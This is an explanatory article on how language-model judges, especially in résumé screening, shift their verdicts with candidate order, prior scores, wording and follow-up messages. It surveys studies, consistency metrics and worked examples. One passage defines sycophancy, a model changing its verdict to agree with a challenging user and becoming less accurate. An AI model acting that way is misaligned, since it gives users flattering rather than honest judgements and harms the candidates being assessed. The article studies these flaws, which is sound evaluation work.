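# Order and follow-up effects when language models evaluate candidates and decisions

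## What are order and follow-up effects in model judgements?

A large language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text, one word or fragment of a word at a time. People now also use these models to score job applications, pick the better of two proposals, or rank a set of answers. A model used this way is called a model judge, or an "LLM-as-a-judge" in the research literature. An order effect is a change in the model's judgement caused only by the order in which it receives the same material. A follow-up effect is a change in its judgement after someone replies to its verdict by disagreeing or asking for a second look.

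Order effects are fairly easy to produce. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) gave four open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) pairs of résumés in which one was stronger by design. With the same candidates and job, all four models picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, picked it less than half the time when it came first.

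### What a model judge receives

A model judge has only text to go on. It has never met the candidate, and it has no memory of the previous file unless the surrounding software supplies one. Instructions, criteria and documents all arrive as a single text, the prompt. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025), a test for models that judge computer code, expresses this as a formula:

J ← LLM(p ⊕ r ⊕ q)

Here p is the task, r is the response or responses to judge, q is the instruction to act as a judge, and J is the verdict. The sign ⊕ stands for any method the user chooses to combine p, r and q. In hiring, p is the job description and r is the candidates' files.

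*Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a study of bias in the screening of anonymised résumés, includes a complete prompt. The prompt first tells the model to act as an expert hiring manager and decide which of two candidates is the stronger match, or declare a tie. It then gives the job description, Resume A and Resume B, and asks for an answer of A, B or Tie. A second version asks for two or three sentences of reasons before the verdict.

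Working systems often also give the judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria with guidance on marking, or the earlier part of a conversation. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* that a judge's earlier score may also remain in the text of a later request, for example as a tag on a revised document or a label from a previous stage of the software.

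Details such as the order of the résumés can affect the answer because the model calculates each new word from all the text before it. No separate channel marks the job description as relevant and the order of the résumés as incidental. Any difference in how the model treats them was learned in training, and may have been learned imperfectly. A line that the employer regards as filing information goes into the same calculation as the candidate's degree. The same property makes the model useful, since it allows a remark on page two of a cover letter to count towards the fourth criterion on the rubric.

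### Single scoring, pairwise comparison and list ranking

Most judging takes one of three forms, which *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists as pointwise (the model scores one candidate alone), pairwise (it chooses between two) and listwise (it puts several in order).

Single scoring can be as simple as the template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which asks for step-by-step reasoning and then a whole number from 1 to 10. Roy and colleagues divide single scoring into four variants: a yes-or-no shortlist decision, a category from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, and a rubric on which the model marks each qualification as present, absent or unclear. These variants can give different results for the same candidate. For a software engineering post, MiniMax-M3's average score for a résumé fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications, and rose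 to 81.2 when they added three desirable ones. But when asked for a yes or no, the model shortlisted every version every time. The same score can also mean different things for different models. The score that best separated a model's own shortlist decisions from its rejections was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

In single scoring, the prompt contains only one candidate, so the order of candidates cannot matter. An employer can still compare two candidates by their scores. Chen and Xiao (2026) used this method in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* to avoid order effects, but their results were still unstable. When they changed a résumé's style or layout but not its qualifications, the small open models they tested reversed between 28.5% and 45.6% of these comparisons.

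*LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) traces pairwise comparison to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 law of comparative judgement. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) reports that a growing number of researchers recommend comparisons over individual scores, on the grounds that relative judgements are more consistent and closer to how people judge. But comparisons take more work. N candidates make N(N−1)/2 pairs, so forty applicants make 780, or 1,560 if the employer shows each pair in both orders. A common remedy is to run only some of the pairs and fit a Bradley–Terry model to the results. In this model, each candidate has a hidden strength s, and the chance that candidate i beats candidate j is s<sub>i</sub>/(s<sub>i</sub> + s<sub>j</sub>). The fitted strengths are those that best explain all the wins and losses together,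 so a win over a strong rival counts for more than a win over a weak one.

List ranking needs the fewest requests and has by far the most possible orders. Roy and colleagues could show four candidates in all 24 orders, but ten candidates can be arranged in more than 3.6 million. An employer who ranks ten people in a single request uses just one of those orders, usually without having thought about which.

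### Temperature and repeated runs

A model can also change its verdict when the prompt and settings stay the same. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software selects one according to the temperature setting. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at temperature zero the software should always take the most likely token, while above zero it picks one at random, weighted by probability.

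Researchers have to run each order many times to distinguish an order effect from random variation. If a model picks candidate A 60% of the time in either order, two single runs will disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A researcher who reversed the order between those runs could easily blame the order for the disagreement.

Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation between identical runs but does not eliminate it. *GYROval* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company Thinking Machines Lab sent a large open model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, because of the way servers group requests into batches. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate at which verdicts flipped between identical runs from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Some models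 newer than these two, including GPT-5, do not let users set the temperature (*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, 2025), so repeating the request is the main way to check for this variation.

This background noise can be small compared with the effect of changing the prompt. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) measured both for one judge that gave two kinds of label, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. When the researchers reran the identical set-up, agreement was at least 0.90 for both kinds. When they reworded the instruction but kept its meaning, agreement fell to 0.68 for one kind and 0.72 for the other.

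Repeated runs at a higher temperature can also help show why a model always chooses whoever comes first. The model might have no preference between the two candidates and use the order to break the tie, or it might prefer one of them but have that preference overridden by the order. Yin and colleagues illustrate the second case with made-up numbers. Candidate a is worth 5 to the model, candidate b is worth 5.1, and coming first adds 0.2. At temperature zero, the first-placed candidate wins in both orders, which looks like indifference. With random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction, a wins 62.5% of the time when first, but b wins 87.5% of the time when first. Over both orders b comes out ahead, which reveals the model's preference. Yin and colleagues regard tie-breaking as relatively harmless. That is fair from the employer's side, but an applicant whom the software always lists last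 might object to losing every tie.

### One application, five influences

Suppose Joan Pritchard is one of forty people who apply to run the accounts office of a county hospital. Her file shows eight years in hospital finance, a professional qualification and a successful change of payroll system. It also includes a reference from her last employer that mentions a year of late reports. The hospital uses a model to score each file and then compare the best four. A recruiter discusses the outcome with the model in a chat window.

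The software has to put Joan's documents in some order. If the reference comes first, the late reports appear before everything good about her. If it comes last, they appear just before the model gives its score. Extra weight on early material is called primacy, and extra weight on material near the end is called recency. The software may also ask for a rating halfway through the file, and that rating then becomes part of the text the model uses to produce its final judgement.

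Joan applied to the same hospital two years ago, and her record still includes the line "Prior score: 2.5" from that round. Anchoring occurs if the model's new score is closer to 2.5 than it would have been without that line.

She still reaches the last four. There are two interview places, so the hospital could ask the model which two people to invite or which two to turn down. Both questions should lead to the same two invitations. If they don't, the model is showing a framing effect, a response to wording alone.

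A model with a position bias favours candidates in a certain place in a list, regardless of who they are. It most often favours the first or last place, although Yin and colleagues also found models that favoured the middle of three. Human interviewers have a related habit of scoring an applicant relative to the previous one. The effect of position is hard to isolate because moving a candidate from third to first in a list of four also changes which candidates are next to each other.

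Suppose a model ranks Joan top among a recruiter's candidates. If the recruiter replies "Please reconsider", that is a neutral follow-up, because it contains no reason and no preferred answer. If the recruiter replies that the finance director thinks Joan is the wrong choice, that is a challenge. Sycophancy is when a model changes its answer to agree with the user and becomes less accurate as a result.

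### The human findings behind the terms

Psychologists found most of these effects in people first. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it showed, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10 and 45 in the group that got 65, and paying people for accuracy made no difference. A person's own partial calculation can also act as an anchor. Students with five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × ... × 1 gave a median of 2,250, while those who saw the same product starting from 1 gave 512. The right answer is 40,320. For framing, Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, described a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. When told that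 a safe programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same expected result, compared with 22% when told that 400 would die. Both effects have held up well. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) tested them on 6,344 people in 36 samples. The framing effect was about half its original size, while anchoring, tested with questions from a different study, was larger than in that study. Framing does not appear every time. Gaines describes an attempt to reproduce it during the Covid pandemic that failed, though others from the same period succeeded.

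The evidence on order is more mixed. Asch (1946), in *Forming impressions of personality*, read one group a list of six traits that ran from "intelligent" and "industrious" to "stubborn" and "envious", and read another group the same list backwards. Most of the first group described an able person with some faults, while most of the second described a person whose problems got in the way of their abilities. Asch thought people formed an impression from the first words and fitted the rest into it. Sullivan (2019), in *The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation*, tested the question again with descriptions such as "fun, witty, and vicious". FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, an entry in an online register of replications, records the result as a small primacy effect. However, *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports that later evidence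 carried more weight when the pieces of evidence conflicted, and that training did not remove the effect. The human findings therefore don't firmly predict whether the beginning or the end of Joan's file should count for more.

### When should a verdict change?

The usual standard is that a verdict should not depend on features that carry no information about merit. Tversky and Kahneman held that rational choice requires preferences not to reverse when only the frame changes. Roy and colleagues apply the same idea to hiring, arguing that names and presentation order should not systematically alter a judgement while the job-relevant evidence stays the same. They also require that removing relevant evidence should never improve an evaluation and adding it should never make one worse. Because a judge that gave everybody 50 out of 100 would meet both conditions, they also expect a judge to distinguish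 between qualifications well enough for the screening it is meant to do. Chen and Xiao similarly note that a changed decision is a sign of instability, but may correct a mistake rather than introduce one.

The hard part is deciding what carries no information, and an earlier score is the clearest example. Kapetanovic and colleagues drew their "prior scores" at random without telling the model, so any influence the scores had was unwarranted. Real scores can carry information, and the same paper acknowledges research in which seeing earlier scores improved human raters' calibration. If Joan's 2.5 came from a panel that interviewed her for this job, the model should take it seriously. If it came from an application for another post two years ago, it deserves some weight, but perhaps not much.

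Similar doubts apply to the other four influences. Third place in the list is uninformative if the software shuffled the names, but quite informative if it sorted them by test result. An applicant who puts the payroll project at the top of a résumé may be indicating that it matters most. Changing "essential" to "desirable" in the instructions alters the job requirements, so a different answer is not a framing effect. Follow-up messages vary in how much evidence they provide. "Are you sure?" provides none. The finance director's disagreement is weak evidence, since directors sometimes know things that are not in the file. If the recruiter writes that Joan's predecessor was to blame for the late reports, and that is true, the model should revise its verdict. Researchers can usefully check whether a bad argument changes the verdict just as much.

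## How is consistency tested?

In most consistency tests, a researcher keeps the candidates' merits fixed, changes one thing that should not matter, and counts how often the verdict changes. The researcher first repeats the request unchanged to measure how much the verdicts vary by chance.

### Repeating the same request

To test how consistently a model chooses between Joan Pritchard's file and a rival's, the researcher sends the identical prompt to the same version of the model ten times, in separate conversations, and records the verdicts. The researcher also has to switch off caching, in which the provider returns a saved answer instead of running the model again, because saved answers would make the model look more consistent than it is.

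Suppose a model picks Joan in seven of ten runs and her rival in the other three. *The Coin Flip Judge?* would report a flip rate of 30%, the share of runs that went against the majority. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, counts the pairs of runs that disagree, which gives 21 out of 45, or 47%. Flip rates from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses a third measure, repetition stability, which is the share of runs that gave the most common answer (here 0.7), averaged over all the questions. The study tested 15 models as judges of answers from about 40 models to two sets of questions, MT-Bench (general requests) and DevBench (software development). The paper reports over 150,000 evaluations in its abstract but over 100,000 in its body. Repetition stability was measured on a sample of the comparisons, each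 run three times at temperature 1. Most judges scored above 0.85, which Shi and colleagues took as evidence that the order effects they found were not random. This threshold is not very demanding, since a judge that tossed a coin between two options would average 0.75 over three runs, because at least two of three tosses always match. The steadiest judges scored much higher, including GPT-4o at 0.98 to 1.00.

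Later studies found that repeated runs sometimes agree almost perfectly and sometimes disagree often. In Ayyagari's ten runs at temperature zero, two runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 disagreed on 0.13% of comparisons in one benchmark, while runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed on 5.2% there and 9.7% in another. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) reports at least 95.5% agreement over five runs for all 12 of its models, and the small Gemma2 9B was more consistent than GPT-4o. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), however, the most reliable judge on MT-Bench, Qwen 3, gave the same judgement in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

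Much of the instability comes from close comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main judge model in Ayyagari's study, gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the comparisons in one benchmark. On the rest, any two runs gave different verdicts about 40% of the time.

### Two repeat-run studies and their weak points

*The Coin Flip Judge?* measured flip rates for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini by running each of 29 comparisons 50 times at temperature 1. The average flip rate was 13.6%. About half the comparisons were almost perfectly stable, but 28% had a flip rate above 20%, and one reached 56%, which was possible because the judge could also declare a tie.

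These figures describe two small models from one company, and the author made the task hard by choosing closely matched answers. The author also shuffled the order of the answers between runs, so the 13.6% combines order effects with ordinary noise. The evidence that GPT-4o-mini favours the first answer is weaker still, because answer A always came from GPT-4o-mini and answer B from GPT-4o. The judge may have preferred its own writing.

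The results of *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* (2026), a July preprint on hiring scores, call for even more caution. Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google produced 4,600 ratings of interview answers on a five-point scale from "No Hire" to "Strong Hire". Reliability was measured by intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than between runs. It ranged from 0.16 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.85 for GPT-5.4 Pro.

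According to the preprint's text, one model exceeded 0.75 and four fell below 0.50, but its table lists three above 0.75 and two below 0.50. The preprint also reports that identical answers got ratings two grades apart depending on the question, but the study had only one answer per question, so those must have been different answers.

Even a correctly calculated correlation can be misread as a sign of inconsistency. GPT-5.4-mini's correlation was only 0.34, but it gave the same rating on every repeat in 60% to 80% of cases. The correlation was low because the model rated nearly all the answers alike, so there was little variation between answers to measure. An employer might reasonably reject such a judge for failing to distinguish between candidates, but not for inconsistency.

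### Swapping the order

In a swap test, the judge sees each pair twice, once with Joan first and once with her rival first. Suppose a judge has to choose a winner in both orders for 100 pairs, with these results:

| Result over both orders | Pairs | Wins for the first slot | Wins for the second slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same candidate wins twice | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| First slot wins twice | 30 | 60 | 0 |
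| Second slot wins twice | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 120 | 80 |

The first slot wins only 120 of the 200 judgements (60%), yet the order decides the winner in 40 of the 100 pairs.

The two figures differ because they combine the same numbers in different ways. Let f be the share of pairs in which the first slot wins twice, and s the share in which the second slot does. Then:

first slot's share of wins = ½ + (f − s)/2

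flip rate = f + s

A second judge with the opposite bias would choose the first slot both times in 10 pairs and the second slot both times in 30. It would choose the first slot 40% of the time overall, and its flip rate would again be 40%. Averaged over both judges, the first slot wins 50% of the time, so a report that gave only the average would show no bias. Opposite biases can also cancel out within one judge if it favours the first slot for nursing posts and the second for clerical ones.

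Shi and colleagues have a measure for each half of this. Position consistency is the share of pairs in which the same candidate wins in every order, so it is 0.60 here. Preference fairness shows the direction of the bias, from −1 (the first slot always wins) through 0 (no lean) to +1 (the second slot always wins). Their formula multiplies the number of flips in each direction by that direction's share of all flips, subtracts, and rescales the result. For two candidates and no ties it simplifies:

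s × s/(f + s) − f × f/(f + s) = s − f

The judge in the table scores 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20. A judge with 20 flips in each direction would score 0, which is "fair" only in the sense that neither slot gains overall, since order would still decide 40 of its pairs.

Among the judges that Shi and colleagues tested, Claude 3 Haiku shows why all three measures are useful. On DevBench it had a repetition stability of 0.90, a position consistency of 0.23 and a preference fairness of 0.75, which means it reliably picked whichever answer came second. Shi and colleagues also found that judges were more consistent when one answer was clearly better. This link comes partly from their method. They estimated the quality gap from the judges' own verdicts and counted inconsistent pairs as ties, so a judge that often changes its verdict when the answers swap places makes them look closer in quality.

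Newer judges are often more consistent. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran swap tests on 17 models in March and April 2026, with built-in reasoning turned off or kept to a minimum where possible. The average flip rate was 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively correct. The JudgeBench flip rate was about 2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.5% for GPT-5.4 and 38% for the older GPT-4o-mini.

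Norman and colleagues also report how far the first slot's share of wins is from 50%. For several judges, that distance is more than half the flip rate, which is impossible under the formulas above when the judge must pick a winner. MT-Bench allows ties, which may explain the mismatch, but the mismatch still makes the flip rates the safer guide.

### What happens when the judge can call a tie

Forcing a choice between two equally good candidates makes some flips almost inevitable, and the obvious remedy is to let the judge answer "equal". *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, November 2026) tested this. Four models summarized 200 science articles from the Guardian, and four judges each compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. Each judge did this once with the article before the summaries and once with it after,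 which made eight settings.

When the judges had to pick a winner, flip rates ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. GPT-OSS-120b's biases toward the first and second slots nearly cancelled out. With the summaries before the article, it picked the first slot in both orders for 11.3% of pairs and the second slot in both orders for 12.3%. The first slot therefore won 49.5% of the time overall, even though order decided nearly a quarter of the pairs.

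If the judge can also answer "equal", it may call a tie in both orders, which is consistent, or in only one, which is not. For GPT-5-mini with the article first, adding this option cut outright reversals from 27.1% of pairs to 12.8%. But in another 26.4% of pairs, the judge called a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other, so the verdict changed with order in 39.2% of pairs, up from 27.1%. Whether the option appears to improve consistency therefore depends on whether the test counts only reversals or every changed verdict.

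Offering the option of a tie reduced reversals in seven of the eight settings but increased total disagreement between the two orders in six. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never declared a tie, yet with the article first its disagreement rose from 53.2% to 69.8%, so merely mentioning the option had changed how it chose between the summaries.

The tie option worked better when Zarei and colleagues had the judges compare the summaries on one criterion at a time and write an analysis before deciding. Adding the tie option and the analysis to criterion-by-criterion judging cut disagreement by 44% to 65%. However, the judges then called a tie in both orders in at least half of the comparisons, and chose the same winner twice in only 9% to 29%. That would be acceptable for an employer who is happy to settle ties by lot or interview, but not for one who expects a ranking. Judges may also fail to call a tie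 when they should. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that models do not reliably abstain between equally qualified candidates.

### Rewording the instructions and changing irrelevant details

To test whether the wording of the instructions affects the verdict, the researcher rewords them without changing their meaning and has the model judge the same candidates again. *The Coin Flip Judge?* compared two such versions on ten questions with two judges, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases. Some of those changes may be noise, since the paper doesn't report how often the majority verdict changes between two sets of runs with the same wording.

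*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) shows how to allow for that noise. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 prompts at temperature zero, in both orders. When Yorke reran the test, the average score moved by about one point out of 100, but the result for 21.2% of the prompts changed between a win, a tie and a loss. Between the first two runs, 56 results moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the average.

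Yorke then replaced the instructions with a version that put accuracy first, and 26.9% of results changed. Simply rerunning the old and new versions changed 21.2% and 19.3% of results. Subtracting the average of those two rates leaves about 6.7 percentage points due to the new instructions. The new version changed the criteria as well as the wording, so it is not a pure paraphrase, but the same subtraction works for paraphrases and swap tests. For numerical scores, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) measures how widely a judge's results spread over several versions of a prompt. The spread depended on both the model and the criterion it was applying.

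The last test changes one irrelevant detail of a file, such as the layout of a résumé. Changing nothing else is difficult, because a rewrite meant to alter only the style can easily drop a qualification. Chen and Xiao therefore automatically checked every rewritten résumé and discarded any that no longer contained the same evidence. They also found that putting the prompt into a model's own chat format helped several models identify the stronger candidates, but did not make their decisions stable. Researchers test for discrimination in a similar way, using matched applications that differ only in the name. Some also test a verdict by disputing it afterwards.

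### More runs or more candidates?

The 4,600 ratings in *Scale Collapse, Model Disagreement, and False Precision* cover only ten interview answers. Extra runs show more precisely how a model treats those ten answers, but not how it would treat others. If a judge is unstable on 15% of answers, a random sample of ten has about a 20% chance (0.85<sup>10</sup>) of including none of the unstable ones, in which case even a thousand runs on each sampled answer would not reveal the problem.

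The cost of too few texts can be estimated. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, 55% of the variation in scores came from differences between questions and 45% from differences between runs. If V is the total variation, the uncertainty (variance) in an average over n texts with R runs each is:

(0.55V + 0.45V/R)/n

Adding texts shrinks both terms, but adding runs per text shrinks only the second. With 500 scores in total, the formula gives a margin of error about five times as large for 10 texts scored 50 times each as for 500 texts scored once each.

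Ayyagari found the same thing in rankings of ten models. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge and 500 prompts, six of the nine gaps between adjacent models were too small to be statistically reliable. The number was still six after Ayyagari removed run-to-run noise from the calculation, so only more prompts could have settled the order of those models.

If an employer's decision to interview Joan depends on a single close comparison, the judge's stability over 500 other applicants is little help to her, so repeating her comparison in both orders is worth the money. *The Coin Flip Judge?* estimates that a majority vote of 11 runs matches the majority of 50 runs 95% of the time on average. The less stable half of its questions needed 15 runs to reach even 90%.

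### A consistent judge can be consistently wrong

*The Coin Flip Judge?* calls a verdict "incorrect" if it differs from the majority of 50 runs, but the majority can also be wrong. Although a majority vote over repeated runs reduces random errors, it can make a systematic error more frequent. If a judge picks the weaker candidate in 80% of runs, a majority vote of 11 runs will pick that candidate about 99% of the time. For this reason, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), which had two small models score each text three times, reports agreement between runs separately from agreement with human ratings.

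Validity is how well a judgement reflects the qualifications it is supposed to measure, and testing it requires an outside standard. JudgeBench has one because its correct answers are known. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B and Claude Opus 4.6 were about equally repeatable on JudgeBench, scoring 0.979 and 0.974 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Excluding ties, however, Opus chose the correct answer 95.6% of the time and Qwen only 64.5%. The swap test, unlike repeatability, did distinguish the two models, with flip rates of 2.2% for Opus and 36.7% for Qwen.

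A judge can pass the swap test and still be wrong. Before Zarei and colleagues equalised the lengths of their summaries, the judges picked the longer one in about 74% of the pairs where they chose a winner. A judge that always picked the longer résumé would choose the same candidate in either order, however many times the employer asked.

A swap test can set limits on a judge's accuracy. Suppose that each of the 100 pairs in the table has one truly better candidate. In the 40 pairs where the verdict changes with the order, one of the two verdicts must be right and the other wrong. The verdicts on the other 60 pairs could all be right or all be wrong, so the judge's accuracy across both orders is between 20% and 80%. If the verdicts never changed with the order, accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

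## Does the order in which candidates are listed change who is chosen?

The order often changes who is chosen. In some experiments it determined the result of every comparison, while in others it barely mattered. Some models favour the candidate listed first and others the one listed last, and the same model can favour one position when the candidates are strong and the other when they are weak.

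### Strong résumés and weak résumés

Yin and colleagues found the reversal between strong and weak candidates in a 2025 experiment on GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, three small models that are now well out of date. GPT-4o-mini wrote résumés for mechanical engineers, registered nurses, journalists and real estate agents at four levels of quality: Best, Good, Mediocre and Weak. The researchers compared résumés only within a level and looked for ones among which the model had no consistent preference, so the gaps in quality were deliberately small.

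The researchers showed each pair of résumés in both orders and moved invented names between the résumés, so that no résumé could win because of its name alone. This gave 768 comparisons for each model at each temperature. The prompt told the model to act as a hiring manager and name the stronger of two candidates for the same job. It did not describe the job or offer a tie as an option.

The table shows how often the first candidate won at temperature 1. Because every pair appeared in both orders, every figure would be about 50% for a model with no position bias.

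| Quality of both résumés | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 100% | 63% | 82% |
| Good | 23% | 11% | 83% |
| Mediocre | 3% | 1% | 8% |
| Weak | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All three models chose the second candidate in every one of their 192 comparisons between weak résumés. GPT-4o-mini chose the first candidate in all 192 comparisons between the best résumés. This shift from first to second as résumé quality fell appeared at both temperature 0 and temperature 1, so the added randomness at temperature 1 did not cause it.

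Averaging over the four levels would hide most of this. Llama 3 8B leaned heavily towards either the first or the second candidate at every level, but its average is 43%, which looks like a slight lean towards the second.

Better résumés are usually longer, so the shift might be due more to the amount of text than to quality. A similar test with colours makes that less likely, because each option was only a word or a short phrase. Yin and colleagues asked models which of two colours was best for a child's room. At temperature 1, GPT-4o-mini chose the first-named colour 98% of the time when both were suitable and 21% of the time when the choice was between onyx and obsidian. For Claude 4 Sonnet, a much more capable model, the figures were 91% and 2%. However, the colour test used only one pair per quality level for each model, and Yin and colleagues did not report a résumé test on Claude 4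 Sonnet.

With only two candidates, the second is also the last, so a third is needed to tell a preference for second place from a preference for last place. Yin and colleagues showed models sets of three résumés in all six orders, for 960 comparisons per model at each temperature. At temperature 1, GPT-4o-mini chose the first candidate in 90% of comparisons when the candidates were at the highest level, but chose the middle one in 82% to 92% at the other three levels. Its tendency to pick the second of two weak candidates was therefore mainly a preference for second place, not last place. Claude 3 Haiku chose the middle candidate most often at one level (47%) and chose the last of three weak candidates 74% of the time. Llama 3 8B shifted from favouring the first candidate to favouring the last, and never favoured the middle.

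The significance tests for these sets of three are hard to interpret. For Claude 3 Haiku's best résumés, the paper reports a chi-square statistic of 19.98, which would normally correspond to a p-value of about 0.00005, but it gives a p-value of 0.18. Both numbers may be averages over the four professions. GPT-4o-mini's preference for the middle résumé is so large that the evidence for it hardly depends on these tests.

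### Names and gender against position

The position bias was weaker for sets of three résumés than for sets of three colours, particularly in Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B. Yin and colleagues traced much of this difference to the candidates' names. If names had no effect, each of the 30 names would have been chosen about 32 times. GPT-4o-mini chose each name between 26 and 38 times, but Claude 3 Haiku chose Christopher Taylor 62 times and Nicole Harris 8 times. In a direct comparison, Claude 3 Haiku chose Christopher Taylor over Andrew Harris in 82 of 128 trials (64%). All the names were common among white Americans, so race does not explain these preferences.

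Gender had a smaller effect than position in nearly every comparison. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini chose the woman in 54.8% of mixed pairs (one man and one woman). At temperature 1, it chose the candidate in its favoured position in 92.8% of mixed pairs and 93.6% of same-gender pairs. The figures were 84.3% and 87.6% for Claude 3 Haiku, and 86.5% and 89.2% for Llama 3 8B.

The one exception was Claude 3 Haiku's choices among the best résumés. It chose the woman 71% of the time and the first candidate only 55% of the time. It chose the woman in 75.8% of comparisons when she was listed first, and the man in 33.6% when he was listed first.

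### Breaking a tie or overriding a preference

A model that picks whichever candidate is listed first, even when the order is reversed, may be breaking a tie, or it may be passing over the candidate it would otherwise rate higher.

Yin and colleagues distinguish robust preferences, fragile preferences and indifference by showing two candidates in both orders equally often and counting each candidate's wins. A preference is robust if the same candidate wins in both orders at temperature zero. It is fragile if each candidate wins half the time at temperature zero but one wins more than half the time at a higher temperature. The model is indifferent if each candidate wins half the time at every temperature.

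The percentages in their example with candidates worth 5 and 5.1 follow from a 0.2 bonus for coming first and random noise added to the difference between the two candidates. The noise is equally likely to take any value from -0.4 to 0.4.

When the better candidate is listed second, its value is 5.1 and the other's is 5.2, so it wins only if noise shifts the difference by more than 0.1 in its favour. This happens in 0.3 of a noise range 0.8 wide, or 37.5% of the time. When the better candidate is listed first, its value is 5.3 and the other's is 5, so it wins unless noise shifts the difference by more than 0.3 against it. It therefore wins in 0.7 of the range, or 87.5% of the time. If both orders are used equally often, the better candidate wins 62.5% of the time.

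The same arithmetic works for other values. If g is the gap between the candidates, p is the bonus for coming first and n is the largest possible noise, then:

better candidate's share when second = ½ + (g − p)/2n

better candidate's share when first = ½ + (g + p)/2n

average over both orders = ½ + g/2n

The bonus p cancels out of the average, so the average depends only on the gap and the noise. This holds as long as the noise is large enough to change the result in either order. If the noise in the example never exceeded 0.1, the candidate listed first would always win. Each candidate would then win half the time across the two orders, and repeating the request would never reveal the preference.

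To look for hidden preferences, Yin and colleagues had each model compare one résumé pair at each level 600 times at temperature 1. The résumés carried the names Ashley Williams and Emily Smith, between which the models had shown little bias. In 5 of the 12 pairs, one résumé won significantly more often, in 54% to 66% of the comparisons. The same test found a preference in 8 of 12 colour pairs. So the models did have a preference in at least some of the pairs where their choice had flipped at temperature zero.

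The other seven résumé pairs do not show that the models were indifferent. In four of them, including GPT-4o-mini's choices between the best résumés, position had decided at least 99% of the earlier comparisons at that level, even at temperature 1. When the first candidate always wins, the result is an even split whatever the model prefers.

Finding a weak preference also takes many runs. Estimating a share near 50% to within five percentage points takes about 400. A preference that only shows up after several hundred requests may not matter much to an employer. Yin and colleagues say that order can make a model choose a "strictly inferior" option, but the option is inferior only by the model's own average choices. They had no outside evidence that the other résumé was better.

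### Résumés of known strength

In November 2026, Roy and colleagues tested larger and newer models on résumés whose relative strength they had set in advance. They took 14 job descriptions from public recruitment material in India, covering software, law, hospital management, medicine and teaching. For each job, GPT-5.6 wrote a baseline résumé that met all the required qualifications and none of the preferred ones. They then made weaker versions by removing evidence of one, two or three required qualifications, and stronger versions by adding one, two or three preferred ones. A software engineer's résumé might lose its line about SQL databases or gain one about Docker, a tool for packaging software. This gave 15 résumés for each job, or 210 in total.

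Fifteen specialists reviewed a sample of these pairs. They agreed that the résumé designed to be stronger was stronger in only 79.6% of 186 judgements, even though the form highlighted the edits.

The four open-weight models were MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. Each judged every résumé 20 times at temperature zero. Three of the six forms of judgement were a single overall verdict on one candidate. The table shows how many of the 14 jobs had a lower average verdict after three required qualifications were removed from the résumé.

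| Form of judgement | MiniMax-M3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Nemotron-3-Ultra | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5 | 12 | 2 | 11 |
| Category, 1 to 5 | 10 | 14 | 10 | 13 |
| Score, 0 to 100 | 13 | 14 | 14 | 14 |

Adding three preferred qualifications raised the score in all 14 jobs for three of the models and in nine for Nemotron-3-Ultra. It raised the rate of yes answers in at most four jobs, partly because a model that already shortlists the baseline résumé every time cannot shortlist the stronger one more often.

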